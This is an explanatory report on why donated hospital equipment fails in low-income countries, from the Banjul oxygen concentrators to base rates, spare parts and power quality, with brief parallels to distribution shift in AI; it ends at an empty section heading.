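# Predicting AI failure from mismatch between design and deployment context

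## What is a mismatch between design and deployment context?

Engineers design a technology for certain surroundings, such as a particular power supply, a certain kind of user, and a repair shop within reach. If people use it somewhere that lacks one of these, it may run badly or not at all, even when nothing inside it is broken. Some of the best-documented cases involve hospital equipment in low-income countries. Artificial intelligence (AI) has a problem that looks similar, where models do well in the laboratory but poorly in a clinic or on a road.

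In 2000 the Royal Victoria Teaching Hospital in Banjul, the main referral hospital of the Gambia, received more than 20 oxygen concentrators from a private group of North American philanthropists. The visitors had asked how they could help, and the chief executive requested concentrators because the hospital was short of oxygen. *Beyond good intentions*, by Howie, Hill and colleagues, reconstructs what happened next from eight interviews and an engineer's examination of the machines. Nurses used a few units, but each stopped after about 30 minutes. After a pause it would start again, then stop again. The donors sent a technical assistant, but within weeks no unit was in use. The local technicians could not fix the machines, and all of them went into storage.

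An oxygen concentrator makes oxygen on site from room air, which is about one fifth oxygen. A compressor pushes the air through sieve beds, which are canisters of a mineral that holds back nitrogen. *Oxygen Generation and Storage* (2021), a primer for health officials by PATH and Clinton Health Access Initiative, gives the typical output as 90% to 96% oxygen. The usual alternative is a steel cylinder, which somebody has to refill and truck back to the hospital. A concentrator needs no deliveries, but it produces oxygen only while it has power.

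When the researchers asked in 2004, staff had several explanations. One person suspected that the Gambian heat was unsuitable for the machines. Another had noticed that they did not look new, and learned that they had arrived used. Someone had also noticed that the machines needed about half the voltage of a Gambian socket. The hospital bought step-down transformers for five or six of them and set these up in intensive care and on the medical and children's wards, but problems began immediately.

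David Peel, an engineer who specializes in concentrators and co-wrote the study, found that the units needed 110 volts at 60 hertz (Hz), while the Gambian supply was 220 volts at 50 Hz. A step-down transformer corrects the voltage but not the frequency. Peel also found signs that the machines had been serviced before shipping, which is some evidence against old age as the cause.

### Why the transformers did not help

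Mains current swings back and forth, and its frequency, in hertz, is the number of full swings per second. A transformer changes the voltage but not the frequency. So after the hospital's repair, the concentrators were running on 110 volts at 50 Hz, a combination that neither North America nor the Gambia supplies.

Motors and transformers are sensitive to the ratio of voltage to frequency. Nidec's *50Hz Operation 60Hz*, a motor manufacturer's guidance note, gives the rule that this ratio must stay constant when the frequency changes. On their home supply, the concentrators got 110 volts at 60 hertz, or about 1.83 volts per hertz. In Banjul they got 110 volts at 50 hertz, or 2.2 volts per hertz, which is 20% too high. A transformer could have restored the ratio by lowering the voltage to about 92 volts, but the motor would still have turned at only five sixths of its proper speed.

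A 20% difference is too much for a transformer because its iron core can carry only so much magnetism. Past that point, called saturation, the current climbs steeply. Elliott Sound Products' *Voltage & Frequency*, a guide for people who buy electrical goods from abroad, reports that a 12.5% rise in voltage more than doubled one transformer's idle current, from 32.3 to 69.6 milliamps. Lowering the frequency by the same share has almost exactly the same effect. The extra current produces heat, which builds slowly, so a quick check usually shows nothing wrong.

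Applying this to Banjul takes a little inference. Howie and colleagues attribute the failures to overheating caused by the wrong voltage and frequency, and they say the units should have malfunctioned just as staff described, but they do not explain how the fault develops in the motor. Still, running for half an hour, stopping, and restarting after a break is how a machine behaves when it heats up until a safety switch trips.

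Neither the donors nor the hospital noticed the frequency mismatch. Every ordinary socket in North America delivers 60 Hz, so a technician who tests a concentrator there has no reason to think about frequency, and the machine passes. The hospital noticed the voltage problem and dealt with it, but had nobody with the expertise to assess the machines. According to Elliott Sound Products, most technicians cannot tell that a transformer is saturating, because they do not know what to look for or lack the instrument that would show it. Once staff had dealt with the voltage, they could reasonably suspect heat and age.

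The relationship between donor and recipient made it harder to ask questions. One interviewee said that a poor country needs donations and cannot set conditions on them. The World Health Organization (WHO) had anticipated this kind of problem in its *Guidelines for Health Care Equipment Donations* (2000), published in March of the year of the gift. The guidelines asked donors to tell recipients about any special requirements, such as electrical power, and warned against the belief that "anything is better than nothing". Howie's team found them only while researching the failure. WHO's *Medical device donations* (2024) still finds that donors are often unaware of the recipient's local context.

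Similar cases have occurred outside Banjul. While the team was preparing its paper, Peel saw an identical case in a hospital in Papua New Guinea. *A framework for the management of donated medical devices* describes abandoned equipment photographed at hospitals in Ghana, which included electrically incompatible oxygen concentrators.

### Four terms

The **design context** of a technology is the set of conditions its makers built and tested it for, including those they never wrote down. The unwritten conditions cause much of the trouble. For example, a device's label may give the voltage but won't include the makers' expectation that users would have access to a workshop familiar with the model, or to spare parts within a few days.

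The **deployment context** is the set of actual conditions in which people use a system: inputs, power and connections, staff, work routines, money and upkeep. These can differ from the official conditions. *Technical results from a trial of the FREO2 Low-Pressure Oxygen Storage system*, a study at a Ugandan hospital, notes that oxygen concentrators recommended for poorer settings need a constant 230 volts at 50 Hz. Clinics in such settings cannot guarantee that, so even a concentrator rated for the official supply may receive power it wasn't designed for.

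A **supporting condition** is something outside the technology that it needs in order to work. *WHO UNICEF Technical Specifications and Guidance for Oxygen Therapy Devices* (2021) lists the concentrator as one part of a complete oxygen system, along with tubing, nasal cannulas, pulse oximeters (which measure the oxygen in a patient's blood), voltage stabilizers, backup power, instruments for checking the gas, tools and spare parts. The system also needs someone who knows how to maintain it.

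A **context mismatch** is a difference between design context and deployment context that changes whether the technology does its job. No two contexts are identical, and most differences between them are harmless. A difference can also be harmful in only one direction. For example, a transformer made for 60 Hz overheats on a 50 Hz supply, while one made for 50 Hz runs slightly cooler at 60 Hz.

So a mismatch depends on both the machine and the place where it is used. In *Meeting oxygen needs in Africa*, Howie, Hill and colleagues later compared concentrators with cylinders for 12 government hospitals and major health centres in the Gambia. They counted power as reliable if it was on for at least 20 hours a day on average. By that standard, concentrators suited two of the facilities, and cylinders were the better choice for the other ten. The comparison used the same concentrator throughout,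 so the difference in suitability came from the sites.

### Mismatch, defect, wear and misuse

Equipment also fails for reasons that have little to do with where it is, and another Gambian hospital helps to separate those failures from the ones caused by the setting. From 2004, a 42-bed hospital near Banjul run by the Medical Research Council (MRC), a British research funder, switched from oxygen cylinders to concentrators. Its power failed about 15 times a week, usually for a minute or so. The hospital therefore put a large battery unit between the mains and the machines, rewired the wards with dedicated sockets, trained the staff and had its own technicians do the maintenance. *Implementation and 8-year follow-up of an uninterrupted oxygen supply system* (Bradley, Light and colleagues, 2016) reports that 12 of the 14 concentrators were still in service by August 2013, at a median age of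 about six years.

That result is strong evidence against the theory that the Gambian climate stops concentrators, since it shows that they can run there for years. It doesn't fully refute the theory, because the MRC hospital was well staffed and chose its machines, most of them models with independent evidence of coping in the tropics. Heat may well have made things worse for the donated units.

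Some parts of the concentrators at the MRC hospital did wear out, and technicians replaced 32 from 2006 on, mostly filters and faulty valves. This is **wear**, which comes with age wherever a machine is used and is fixed by replacing parts. Staff also sometimes plugged a concentrator into an ordinary wall socket instead of the battery-backed one, so the next power cut would have stopped the oxygen. This is **misuse**, which is fixed by training. Elliott Sound Products describes a **defect** in step-down transformers from an online auction site. They were wired wrongly and had no earth connection, so they would endanger users in any country.

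Most cases can be sorted by asking whether a new, soundly made unit, used according to the manual, would fail at the site but work where its makers tested it. If so, the problem is a context mismatch. The donated concentrators fit this description because a new one of the same type would have had the same trouble with a 50 Hz supply. The four-way split is a working distinction that does not come from Howie's study, but it affects which remedy a hospital chooses. A hospital that blamed wear might have asked for newer American machines and seen them stop after half an hour too. One that blamed the nurses would have paid for training that did not fix the problem.

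Mismatch can be hard to separate from wear and misuse. PATH and Clinton Health Access Initiative recommend washing a concentrator's coarse filters weekly, and more often where there is dust, so wear comes sooner in a dusty ward. Misuse is even harder to separate. If the makers assumed a trained user and the hospital cannot train one, using the wrong socket begins to look like the result of a missing supporting condition, and calling it carelessness seems unfair. WHO lists untrained local users among the reasons donated devices stop functioning. When a single failure has two causes, recording both is better than choosing one.

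When the Banjul concentrators failed, they sounded an alarm and stopped, so the nurses knew within the hour. *Providing oxygen to children and newborns*, an assessment of hospitals in southwest Nigeria, found technical problems that included faulty sieve beds and a missing low-oxygen alarm. Users there said they had not known that their concentrators were producing poor-quality oxygen. In a **silent failure** like this, the system seems to work, and its users do not notice that the output is useless or wrong. Wear or poor manufacture probably caused the failures in Nigeria, but a mismatch can also cause a silent failure.

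### From oxygen to AI

The form of mismatch that AI researchers study most is **distribution shift**, a difference between the data developers trained a model on and the data it receives in use. A model trained on sharp scans from one hospital's equipment may misread grainier scans from another hospital. Distribution shift is a mismatch in what goes into the system, as the 50 Hz supply was in Banjul, so it covers only part of the deployment context. A dropped internet connection, or a nurse with no time to act on the result, may not show up in the data at all.

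It is unclear whether the causes of equipment failure also apply to AI, and there are decent reasons to doubt it. An oxygen concentrator has a short list of physical requirements, some of them printed on its case, but nobody knows how to write an equivalent list for a large model. A concentrator also tends to stop when it is connected to the wrong power supply, while a model given unfamiliar input will usually still return an answer, which may look like all its others. However, an AI system in a clinic needs electricity, a network connection, staff who understand it and someone to pay for its upkeep, and donated equipment often lacks these same things.

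Somebody who knew what to look for could easily have predicted the failure in Banjul from the two frequencies. Without that knowledge, the donors could still have tested for it by sending one concentrator ahead and asking the hospital to run it on a transformer for an hour. A ten-minute test would have been too short, because the units typically ran for about 30 minutes before they stopped.

People sometimes predict this kind of failure and are ignored. *Voltage & Frequency* describes a case at an Australian company where its writer once worked. The company took delivery of six large power supplies built in the United States for 60 Hz. The writer warned that they would overheat on Australia's 50 Hz mains, but management thought this alarmist. The first one burnt out within two weeks, filled a computer room with smoke and shut down a call centre. This account comes from the person who turned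 out to be right, and warnings that come to nothing rarely get written up. Anyone who wants to know how far such predictions can be trusted has to count those too.

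## How often does donated hospital equipment fail?

The Banjul concentrators are on record because they failed. People have little reason to write a paper about a shipment that works, so even a long list of cases like Banjul can't show how common failure is. Measuring that requires counting machines, including the ones that work. A good count would give a **base rate**, the share of comparable past cases that failed. A prediction should start from the base rate before considering the details of a new case.

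Donors and health officials variously say that 40% of donated equipment is out of service, that 70% is, or that only 10% to 30% ever comes into use. Only the 40% figure comes from a published count, and that count was not of donated equipment.

### The count behind the 40%

In 2011 two researchers, partly funded by WHO, checked the common claim that most medical equipment in poor countries is broken. Published estimates ran as high as 96%, mostly without data. The researchers gathered hospital inventories made between 1986 and 2010 in 16 countries and excluded non-medical items, which left 112,040 pieces of equipment. They counted a country as developing if the United Nations ranked its human development as low or medium.

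A machine is **out of service** if it is not being used for its purpose when surveyed, whether because it is broken, uninstalled or not understood by staff. The researchers put the share out of service in developing countries at 38.3%, or 42,925 pieces. National figures ranged from under 1% in Costa Rica to 47% in Venezuela. The type of machine mattered less than one might expect, with 32% of anaesthesia machines and 47% of X-ray machines out of service. The researchers found no documentation for any figure above 50%.

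The percentage and the count don't quite match. The 42,925 idle machines are 38.3% of all 112,040 pieces, but only 93% of those pieces, about 104,200, were in developing countries. If all the idle machines were there too, the rate for developing countries is 41.2%. If some were in other countries, the rate is lower, but it would still be about 37.7% if the remaining 7,800 pieces were idle at the same rate as Venezuela's. The researchers round the figure to "about 40%", which is reasonable in either case.

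A bigger problem is that the inventories listed all of a hospital's equipment, whether or not it was donated. Yet the researchers themselves later concluded that about 40% of donated X-ray machines do not work, and others have made similar claims. *Access to Medical Devices in Low-Income Countries*, a National Academy of Medicine paper by Compton and colleagues, gives 40% as the estimated share of donated equipment that is out of service. The headline of TIME's *Why 40% of Donated Medical Equipment Goes Unused in Poor Countries* applies the figure to donated equipment, but the article's text gives "as much as 40%" for all health-care equipment.

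The out-of-service rate for donated equipment could differ from the 40% rate for all equipment, depending on how much of the equipment was donated. WHO's 2000 donation guidelines state that international donors or foreign governments fund nearly 80% of equipment in some countries. Suppose 80 of a hospital's 100 machines were donated, and 40 of the 100 are out of service. If all 20 non-donated machines are out of service, so are 20 of the 80 donated ones, or 25%. If all 20 work, 40 of the 80 donated machines are out of service, or 50%. If only half the machines were donated, the rate for donated machines could be anything from zero to 80%. The 40% figure is therefore a reasonable guess for donated equipment only where donors supply nearly all equipment.

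### Where the other two figures come from

Both appear in more modest form in WHO's 2000 guidelines. The guidelines state on page 10 that "up to 70 per cent" of equipment in sub-Saharan Africa lies idle. They give no source, and they define health care equipment broadly enough to include vehicles and water and sanitation equipment. Kwankam, one of the three editors, wrote in an article about the guidelines that the 70% applied only "in some countries".

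The 10% to 30% figure appears 12 pages later, in a passage about used equipment. The guidelines warn that few documented case histories exist, and they present the figure as informed opinion. They report "the sense among some biomedical engineers" and other experienced health workers that less than 30% of used equipment, perhaps as little as 10%, ultimately becomes operational.

The qualifications had disappeared by September 2010. In WHO's *Medical devices* (2010), a speech to the first Global Forum on Medical Devices, Margaret Chan, then WHO's director-general, said that roughly 70% of the more complicated machines don't work on arrival. This differs from the earlier claim in both the machines it covers and the moment it describes. She also said that "recent studies suggest" only 10% to 30% of donated equipment ever becomes operational, without naming the studies. A year later, WHO's revised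 donation guidance attributed the same range to "one estimate" and cited a 2010 WHO background paper. Somebody may have collected new data in between, but the researchers behind the 2011 inventory count, who knew the speech, wrote that they knew of no independent, peer-reviewed study that tracked a shipment of donated equipment to its final disposition.

Both numbers are still in use:

- Scottish Government's *10 Steps to Safe Medical Equipment Donations* (2023) attributes to WHO an estimate that up to 70% of donated equipment is non-operational, with no limit to Africa. NHSScotland Assure's *High Level Guide to Ethical Donations of Medical Equipment* (2025) quotes that sentence to Scottish health boards.
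- Paustian, Gøl and colleagues (2025), in *Medical equipment in the global south*, apply the 70% to donated equipment in sub-Saharan Africa. They also state that 40% to 70% of all equipment in poorer countries' hospitals is out of order, and they cite the 2011 count as well, at 38.4%.
- *How to improve regulatory practices for refurbished medical devices* gives the 10% to 30% as plain fact.
- Vinci, Kwong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable electricity to advance quality health care in low-resource settings*, do the same. In their sentence the 70% has changed its meaning again and is now the share of equipment in sub-Saharan Africa that is donated. The lead author works at WHO.

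The 10% to 30% estimate is poorly sourced but could still be true, and the inventory data don't rule it out. Suppose a hospital receives 100 donated machines, gets 25 of them running and stores the other 75 in a shed without listing them. If 10 of the 25 later break down, the inventory will show 40% out of service, even though only 25% of the donated machines ever worked. The 2011 researchers suspected a similar problem and thought their own figure might be too low, because hospitals may leave broken machines off their lists.

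### Early failures and late failures

An inventory is also a poor guide to mismatch because it is a snapshot, and very different histories can produce the same one. Suppose a hospital acquires ten machines a year, and each works for six years and then sits broken for four before the hospital removes it. At any time the hospital has 60 working machines and 40 broken ones, although every machine gave six years of service. Suppose a second hospital also acquires ten a year, but four of every ten never work and the other six run for ten years, after which the hospital clears out the whole batch. It also has 60 working machines and 40 broken ones.

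In the first hospital, equipment wears out and is slow to be discarded. This case is realistic, because the 2011 researchers reported that many hospitals had no system for disposing of broken equipment. The second hospital looks more like Banjul, where the power supply was wrong for the machines from the first day. Telling the two hospitals apart requires knowing how long ago each machine arrived.

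Between 2010 and 2012, Emmerling, Dahinten and Malkin surveyed 3,421 pieces of equipment in five departments of 64 hospitals in Honduras, Rwanda and Cambodia (*Problems with systems of medical equipment provision*, 2018). For each piece, they recorded when it had arrived, whether the hospital had bought it, borrowed it or received it as a gift, whether it had a service contract, and whether it worked.

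In the first year after arrival, donated equipment was more likely to be out of service than bought and borrowed equipment combined (p < 0.01, meaning that a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time if the groups were alike). Five to six years after arrival, bought equipment was more likely to be out of service than donated equipment (p < 0.05). Borrowed equipment was the most likely of the three to be in service. Service contracts made no significant difference except for highly complex machines, where they helped considerably (p < 0.001).

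The first-year result is about what we would expect if mismatch were common among donated machines. If a machine needs the wrong voltage or a part nobody sells locally, the problem usually appears soon after it arrives. Buyers also choose their machines, and Emmerling and colleagues suggest that hospitals look more carefully at equipment they pay for or borrow. But donated machines may also have arrived broken or worn out, which would produce the same early failures without any mismatch. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know the cause of each failure as well as its timing.

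Bought equipment may do worse than donated equipment at five or six years because the weakest donated machines have already been thrown out. Wear is the natural explanation for failures at that age, but it doesn't obviously explain the difference. To use invented numbers, suppose 40 of 100 donated machines fail in the first year and are thrown out, and 15 of the remaining 60 have failed by year five. A surveyor then finds 25% of the donated machines out of service. If 10 of 100 bought machines fail early and are thrown out, and 30 of the remaining 90 have failed by year five, the surveyor finds 33%. The bought machines look worse, even though only 40 of the original 100 have failed, compared with 55 of the donated ones. A survey that visits each hospital once can't rule out this explanation.

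It also compares different shipments. The six-year-old machines had arrived around 2005 and the new ones around 2011, and donors may have changed their habits in between. The later result is also statistically weaker, and if the team compared the groups at many ages, one difference at that level could easily be due to chance. The loan result is uncertain for a similar reason, because a lender can take back a broken machine, which removes it from the count. Even so, a lender still owns the machine and so has a reason to keep it running, which a donor in another country may not. The first-year gap for donated equipment is the finding most relevant to mismatch, and probably the most reliable.

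### More recent counts

Woldeyohanins, Molla and colleagues (2025), in *The availability and functionality of medical equipment*, surveyed all eight top-level public hospitals in Ethiopia's Amhara region in May and June 2023. They used a health ministry list of 78 kinds of equipment that such hospitals should have. Of 2,259 pieces, 572 (25.3%) were non-functional. That rate is about half the low end of an estimate cited at the start of the paper and attributed to WHO, that 50% to 80% of equipment in poorer countries is broken or scarce.

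The share of equipment that was non-functional varied widely between hospitals. It was 13.4% in Dessie and 42.7% in Debre Birhan. Both hospitals are in the same region and are supposed to own the same equipment, so a forecast based only on the regional average would have been badly wrong for either. Their machines were not in fact identical, which may explain some of the gap. The rest presumably comes from other differences between the hospitals.

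The fall from about 40% to 25% does not necessarily show progress, because the two figures describe different places. The eight hospitals are the top tier of 98 in the region, and Woldeyohanins and colleagues counted only listed items. They also give a comparison from elsewhere in Amhara. The region's official equipment records covered 8,260 pieces and showed 10.1% as non-functional. When supervisors made random visits to hospitals in eight zones, they looked at 1,200 pieces and found that 368 did not work and 64 had never been installed, a total of 36%. The visits may not have covered the same facilities as the records, but a gap this size is a good reason to distrust any figure that comes only from hospital records. Costa Rica's rate of under 1% therefore looks doubtful, and the 2011 count also consists mostly of hospitals' own reports.

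Some newer fieldwork doesn't give a failure rate. In the summer of 2024, volunteers working with Paustian and colleagues obtained or compiled inventories of 1,306 pieces of equipment at one Ugandan hospital and 123 at another. One hospital had no electronic inventory, so the volunteers went through every ward, office and storage area. They repaired 51 machines and gave up on 36. Those 87 machines are only the ones a few people had time to work on in five weeks, so dividing 87 by the total wouldn't show how much of the equipment was broken.

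The best result comes from *The effect of eye health system strengthening on the productivity of services* (Koech, Karimurio and colleagues, 2026), which checked 53 expensive eye-care devices that a charity-backed project had supplied to eight government hospitals in Kenya. After an average of 14 months in operation, 50 of the 53 (94%) worked and 49 were in routine use. The project had also trained eye-care staff and biomedical technicians, and every hospital had maintenance staff and a maintenance system. The 94% figure is probably too high, because the evaluators picked the devices deliberately rather than at random and the study involved the charity that ran the project. Still, the result shows that heavy losses in the first year are avoidable.

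### What a usable base rate would need

A donor would want to know how many of 100 machines shipped to this kind of hospital will be working and in use a year from now, and none of these numbers measures that. To find out, somebody would have to list the machines when they leave the donor and trace every one later, including those stuck in customs, stolen, still in the crate or already scrapped. Counting only the machines present at the hospital would leave out the worst failures. Checks on arrival, after a year and after five years would separate early problems from wear, and recording the cause of each failure would separate mismatch from machines that arrived broken. The results would also need to be split by type of machine, type of hospital and source, because the Amhara hospitals differ so much.

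Some limited data on this exists. The Gambian hospital that bought its own concentrators followed 14 of them for years, and Paustian and colleagues cite a 2015 study on the durability of equipment donated to a single rural clinic. Compton and colleagues have called for routine data on what happens to donations. Progress seems slow, though. *Assessment of the medical equipment supply chain*, a study of the Democratic Republic of Congo, still reports that few in-depth assessments of equipment systems in low-income countries have been published.

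Until better data arrive, a fair starting guess is that a machine in the inventory of a hospital in a poor country has a 25–40% chance of being out of service. No published figure is very reliable for a donated machine that hasn't left the donor's warehouse. Such a machine is probably more likely to fail than one the hospital chose itself, at least in the first year. A donor who wants a better estimate has to look at the specific machine and hospital.

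## Why does donated hospital equipment fail?

Most researchers who study this question ask hospital staff what went wrong. In a study published in 2010, volunteers tested the causes by trying to fix the machines. Between 2003 and 2008, about 100 engineers, technicians and engineering students volunteered at 60 hospitals in 11 countries, including Ghana, Honduras and Tanzania. They had a basic toolkit, internet access, up to 50 US dollars for local parts and experienced engineers to ask for advice, but they could not import parts. A repair counted only if the staff went back to using the machine.

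The volunteers got 1,821 of 2,529 medical devices (72%) back into use. Of the 1,704 repairs they described well enough for reviewers to classify, 25% involved installation or user training, 19% plumbing, 18% electrical work, 18% mechanical work, 14% power supplies (such as plugs, batteries and fuses) and 5% motors. The machines that needed installation or training were not broken. Somebody had to install them or, more often, show the staff how they worked, because most of the hospitals had received used equipment without manuals.

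These are shares of the documented repairs, but the study sometimes treats them as shares of all the equipment. It states that 25% of the equipment reported out of service was working, but 25% of the 1,704 documented repairs is about 430 machines, or 17% of the 2,529 studied. The same error affects its best-known result. The researchers listed 107 basic skills, each of which they thought a person who could read, write and do fractions would learn within two hours. These skills were enough for 1,132 repairs, or 66% of those documented. The study concludes that a technician with this training could restore 66% of a hospital's out-of-service equipment. But 1,132 is only about 45% of the devices studied, or 48% if the poorly documented repairs were equally easy. Even so, an estimated five weeks of classes could prepare a technician to repair nearly half of the equipment.

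A successful repair also doesn't always reveal why the device failed. If a voltage surge blew a fuse, the next surge will blow the new one, and the study reports no return visits. The transformers in Banjul, for example, would have seemed to fix the power supply for about half an hour. Many of the devices were also simple. Blood pressure devices, bedside monitors and lamps made up 27% of the total, while X-ray machines and ventilators made up about 2% each.

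### Why technicians blame spare parts

In earlier interviews, technicians in developing countries had named the lack of spare parts as a main cause of idle equipment. That is hard to reconcile with a 72% success rate without imported parts. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to the interviews covering only hospitals that have technicians, while 38 of the 60 hospitals in their study had one technical employee or none.

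This seems right, and it suggests the technicians were not mistaken. A good technician soon fixes loose plugs and blown fuses, so the machines left on the bench are the ones that need something the hospital can't get. The technician therefore names parts as the problem. In a hospital without a technician, the easy faults also pile up, so a visiting volunteer finds plenty to fix.

The study also deliberately excluded many supply problems. Some machines lacked only consumables, supplies that get used up, such as electrodes or laboratory chemicals. If staff could not replace the consumables, reuse them or buy them locally, the volunteers returned the machine and did not count it. The researchers call missing consumables one of the most common reasons for idle equipment, but they don't say how many machines they excluded. For example, if 30 of 100 idle machines lacked only consumables and volunteers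 fixed 72% of the other 70, they would restore about 50% of all the idle equipment.

If technicians name spare parts as the main barrier to repair because they have already fixed everything else, that complaint should become more common as workshops improve. Some evidence for this comes from NEST360, a programme that supplies newborn-care equipment to African hospitals and trains their staff. *Strengthening biomedical engineering systems in sub-Saharan Africa* (Wainaina, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) reports assessments of hospital workshops in Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Tanzania in 2020–2021 and again in 2023. The median workshop went from having 14% of the listed tools to 62%, and from under 5% of the listed spare parts to about 15%. Yet the share of hospitals that named parts as the biggest barrier to repair rose from 58% (30 of 52) to 78% (49 of 63). The two rounds covered somewhat different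 hospitals, and one person answered for each hospital, so the results support the explanation but don't prove it.

Parts are hard to get. In the eight Ethiopian hospitals that Woldeyohanins and colleagues surveyed, a lack of parts and accessories accounted for 51% of the non-functional equipment, and difficulty with installation for another 17%. One informant's hospital had a list of 800 machines and could get parts for about 20 of them a year. Another had the money but couldn't find the parts, because there were few suppliers and more than 20 brands of microscope alone. National guidance calls for donated equipment to come with two years' worth of parts and accessories, but staff reported that most donations did not.

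This is a context mismatch because a small market can't support dealers for 20 brands. Even if every donor chooses a well-made microscope, the hospital can end up with a collection that nobody can maintain.

The 2024 Ugandan fieldwork also suggests that missing parts prevent repairs. Paustian and colleagues' volunteers carried some spare parts and searched hospital storerooms and nearby shops for others, but a missing part was still the most common reason they gave up on a machine. Their success rate of 59% (51 of 87) is lower than the earlier 72%, but only four volunteers did the work.

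### Concentrators that blow plain air

In all these cases, somebody knew that the machine wasn't working. *Providing oxygen to children and newborns* reports the clearest evidence of what happens when nobody knows. The research team visited 12 hospitals in southwest Nigeria in April 2015, then tested all 57 concentrators at the eight hospitals that had them, using calibrated oxygen analysers. Some of the concentrators had been donated, and the hospitals or the state had bought others from local suppliers.

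Fifty of the 57 machines turned on and blew gas, but 24 of those blew plain air. Another 23 produced some extra oxygen but fell short of the 85% purity that WHO recommends. Only three reached 85%, and one of them was incompatible with Nigeria's electricity supply. That left two of the 57 machines (3.5%) fit for use.

When a concentrator's sieve beds fail, its compressor still pushes air through. A nurse hears the motor and feels gas coming out of the tube, but can't see or smell that it is air rather than oxygen. Many manufacturers sell a built-in purity indicator as an option, but none of the 57 machines had one, and no hospital had an analyser. A pulse oximeter might have shown that a child's blood oxygen was not rising, but only one of the 12 hospitals routinely used one for children, and eight of that hospital's ten concentrators were also unfit. A low reading can also mean that the child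 is getting sicker, so staff may not suspect the machine.

Silent failures can also make reported failure rates too low. A surveyor who checked whether these concentrators turned on would have recorded 88% as working. Inventories usually rely on this kind of check or on what staff report, so the share of useless equipment may be well above the share listed as out of service.

A silent failure can also do more harm than a breakdown, because staff who know a machine has stopped can look for an oxygen cylinder or refer the patient elsewhere. The researchers estimated that 1,595 of the 3,708 children who received oxygen in 2014 and 2015 got a substandard supply, and that faulty equipment may have contributed to 35 to 70 deaths. These estimates are rough because they assume that proper oxygen would have reduced deaths by 20% to 40%, and because the researchers did not know which machine had treated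 which child. Once the hospitals had the test results, they removed every unfit concentrator from use.

The tests do not show how much of this was due to mismatch. Poor manufacture probably played a part, because three of the 22 machines from brands with American or European clearance reached 85%, while none of the other 35 did. At one hospital, none of the ten machines was fit, although the typical one had run for only 551 hours, or about three weeks of continuous use. But 19 of the 22 machines from cleared brands also fell short. A purity indicator can be optional where a technician regularly measures the output, but without either one, a worn sieve bed goes unnoticed.

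### Electricity

Hospital staff often blame the power supply, and sensors have confirmed that it is poor. Vinci and colleagues bring together measurements from health facilities in three countries:

| | Nigeria | DR Congo | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities measured | 93 | 25 | 210 |
| Time with voltage within 10% of nominal | 27% | 74% | 87% |
| Time with frequency within 10% of nominal | 98% | 85% | 99.9% |
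| Average outages per day | 2.05 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Median length of an outage | 6 minutes | 13 minutes | 1 minute |

A device that tolerates a 10% variation in voltage would have suitable power only about a quarter of the time in the Nigerian facilities. In the Kenyan facilities, the voltage was usually fine, but the power failed more than once a day. The same machine might need a voltage stabilizer in Nigeria and a small battery in Kenya. These facilities may not represent their countries, so a donor would still have to measure the supply at the receiving hospital.

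Power outages interrupt treatment even when they don't damage equipment. *Oxygen Inequity in the COVID-19 Pandemic and Beyond* (Ross and Wendel, 2023) cites a study of 11 facilities in rural Kenya with a median of seven outages a week. An estimated 32% of patients had their oxygen interrupted, for 11 minutes on average, and staff used backup cylinders in only 28% of cases.

Sensors measure the electricity supply but can't show how many machines it ruins. Repair records give some idea of the damage. In Uganda, power problems such as blown fuses and worn batteries were the most common cause of failure, ahead of mechanical faults such as broken heating elements. *Global Veterinary Diagnostic Laboratory Equipment Management and Sustainability*, a survey of animal-health laboratories, found that those in Africa most often reported delayed maintenance, electricity problems and overuse as causes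 of malfunction.

Solar panels and batteries can help, but they need upkeep too. Vinci and colleagues put annual operation and maintenance at 3% to 5% of the equipment's initial cost. Batteries need replacing every five to seven years, and new ones can cost up to 35% of the initial investment. Many donors pay for the installation and expect the hospital or the health ministry to cover the rest. Vinci and colleagues describe solar systems that stopped working properly within a few years as a result, though they note that systematic data on failure rates are scarce.

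### Heat and dust

There is much less evidence on climate. In *Barriers and facilitators for the provision of radiology services in Zimbabwe*, hospital staff reported that unreliable air conditioning had contributed to X-ray machines overheating. They also blamed age, overuse and erratic electricity, but thought the main cause was a lack of servicing. As for dust, none of the 57 concentrators in Nigeria had a clean external filter, so the tests can't show how much difference a clean one would have made.

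None of these studies measured how many machines failed because of heat or dust. Heat causes more trouble when the air conditioning has failed, and dust causes more when nobody washes the filters, so a donor who blames the climate may miss a problem that is cheaper to fix.

### Skills, maintenance and reporting

Lack of training can keep a machine idle from the day it arrives. Only two of the eight Ethiopian hospitals confirmed that they installed all new equipment immediately, and only four had operating manuals. Several informants thought untrained users caused most failures, but these informants were department heads and engineers. The researchers did not interview the clinicians who use the equipment every day.

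Hospitals may also lack technical staff when they need them. Wainaina and colleagues found that in most of the four countries, the median hospital had no biomedical staff at night or on weekends. Preventive maintenance is easy to neglect because skipping it has no immediate effect. One Zimbabwean radiographer had never seen anyone come to service a machine in a government hospital.

When a machine breaks, the news may not reach anyone who can pay for the repair. *Assessment of the medical equipment supply chain* describes this problem in the health system of the Democratic Republic of Congo, using policy documents and 42 interviews. Health centres report each month how many days each of only six items was out of order: electricity, the refrigerator, the microscope, the glucometer, the spectrometer and the centrifuge. Hospitals also report on 12 others, including the photocopier and the motorcycle.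 National and provincial officials, who have access to money, see only this short list, while the full inventories are held by health centres and local health offices that have little or no money for equipment.

A health centre employee explained that staff called a technician for equipment they had bought themselves, but did not touch equipment from partner organizations and reported it to the local health office instead. A simple fault in a donated refrigerator may therefore have to wait for somebody outside the clinic. Interviews like these can show how repairs are delayed, but not how many machines are awaiting repair.

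A silent failure would not appear on the monthly form even if the form listed every device. Staff report the number of days a machine was out of order, and they would enter zero for a concentrator they believed was working.

### Equipment nobody needed

A machine can also work and still be useless to the hospital that receives it. An Ethiopian informant complained that donations were not based on need and did not account for the hospital's skills. Ross and Wendel report that some donations during the COVID-19 pandemic included too many ventilators and other invasive devices for places not equipped to use them. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, a local health official said the national programme had already assigned vaccine refrigerators to particular clinics, and the local office could not move them even when another clinic urgently needed one.

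There don't seem to be good numbers on how often donated equipment sits idle because the hospital has no use for it. An inventory will probably list an unwanted ventilator as uninstalled, the same as one that staff badly want but can't connect. Repair studies don't help much either, since getting a machine running doesn't show whether the hospital has patients who need it. Asking the hospital before shipping would prevent some of these cases, but not all, because the Banjul hospital had asked for its concentrators.

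### Does support keep equipment working?

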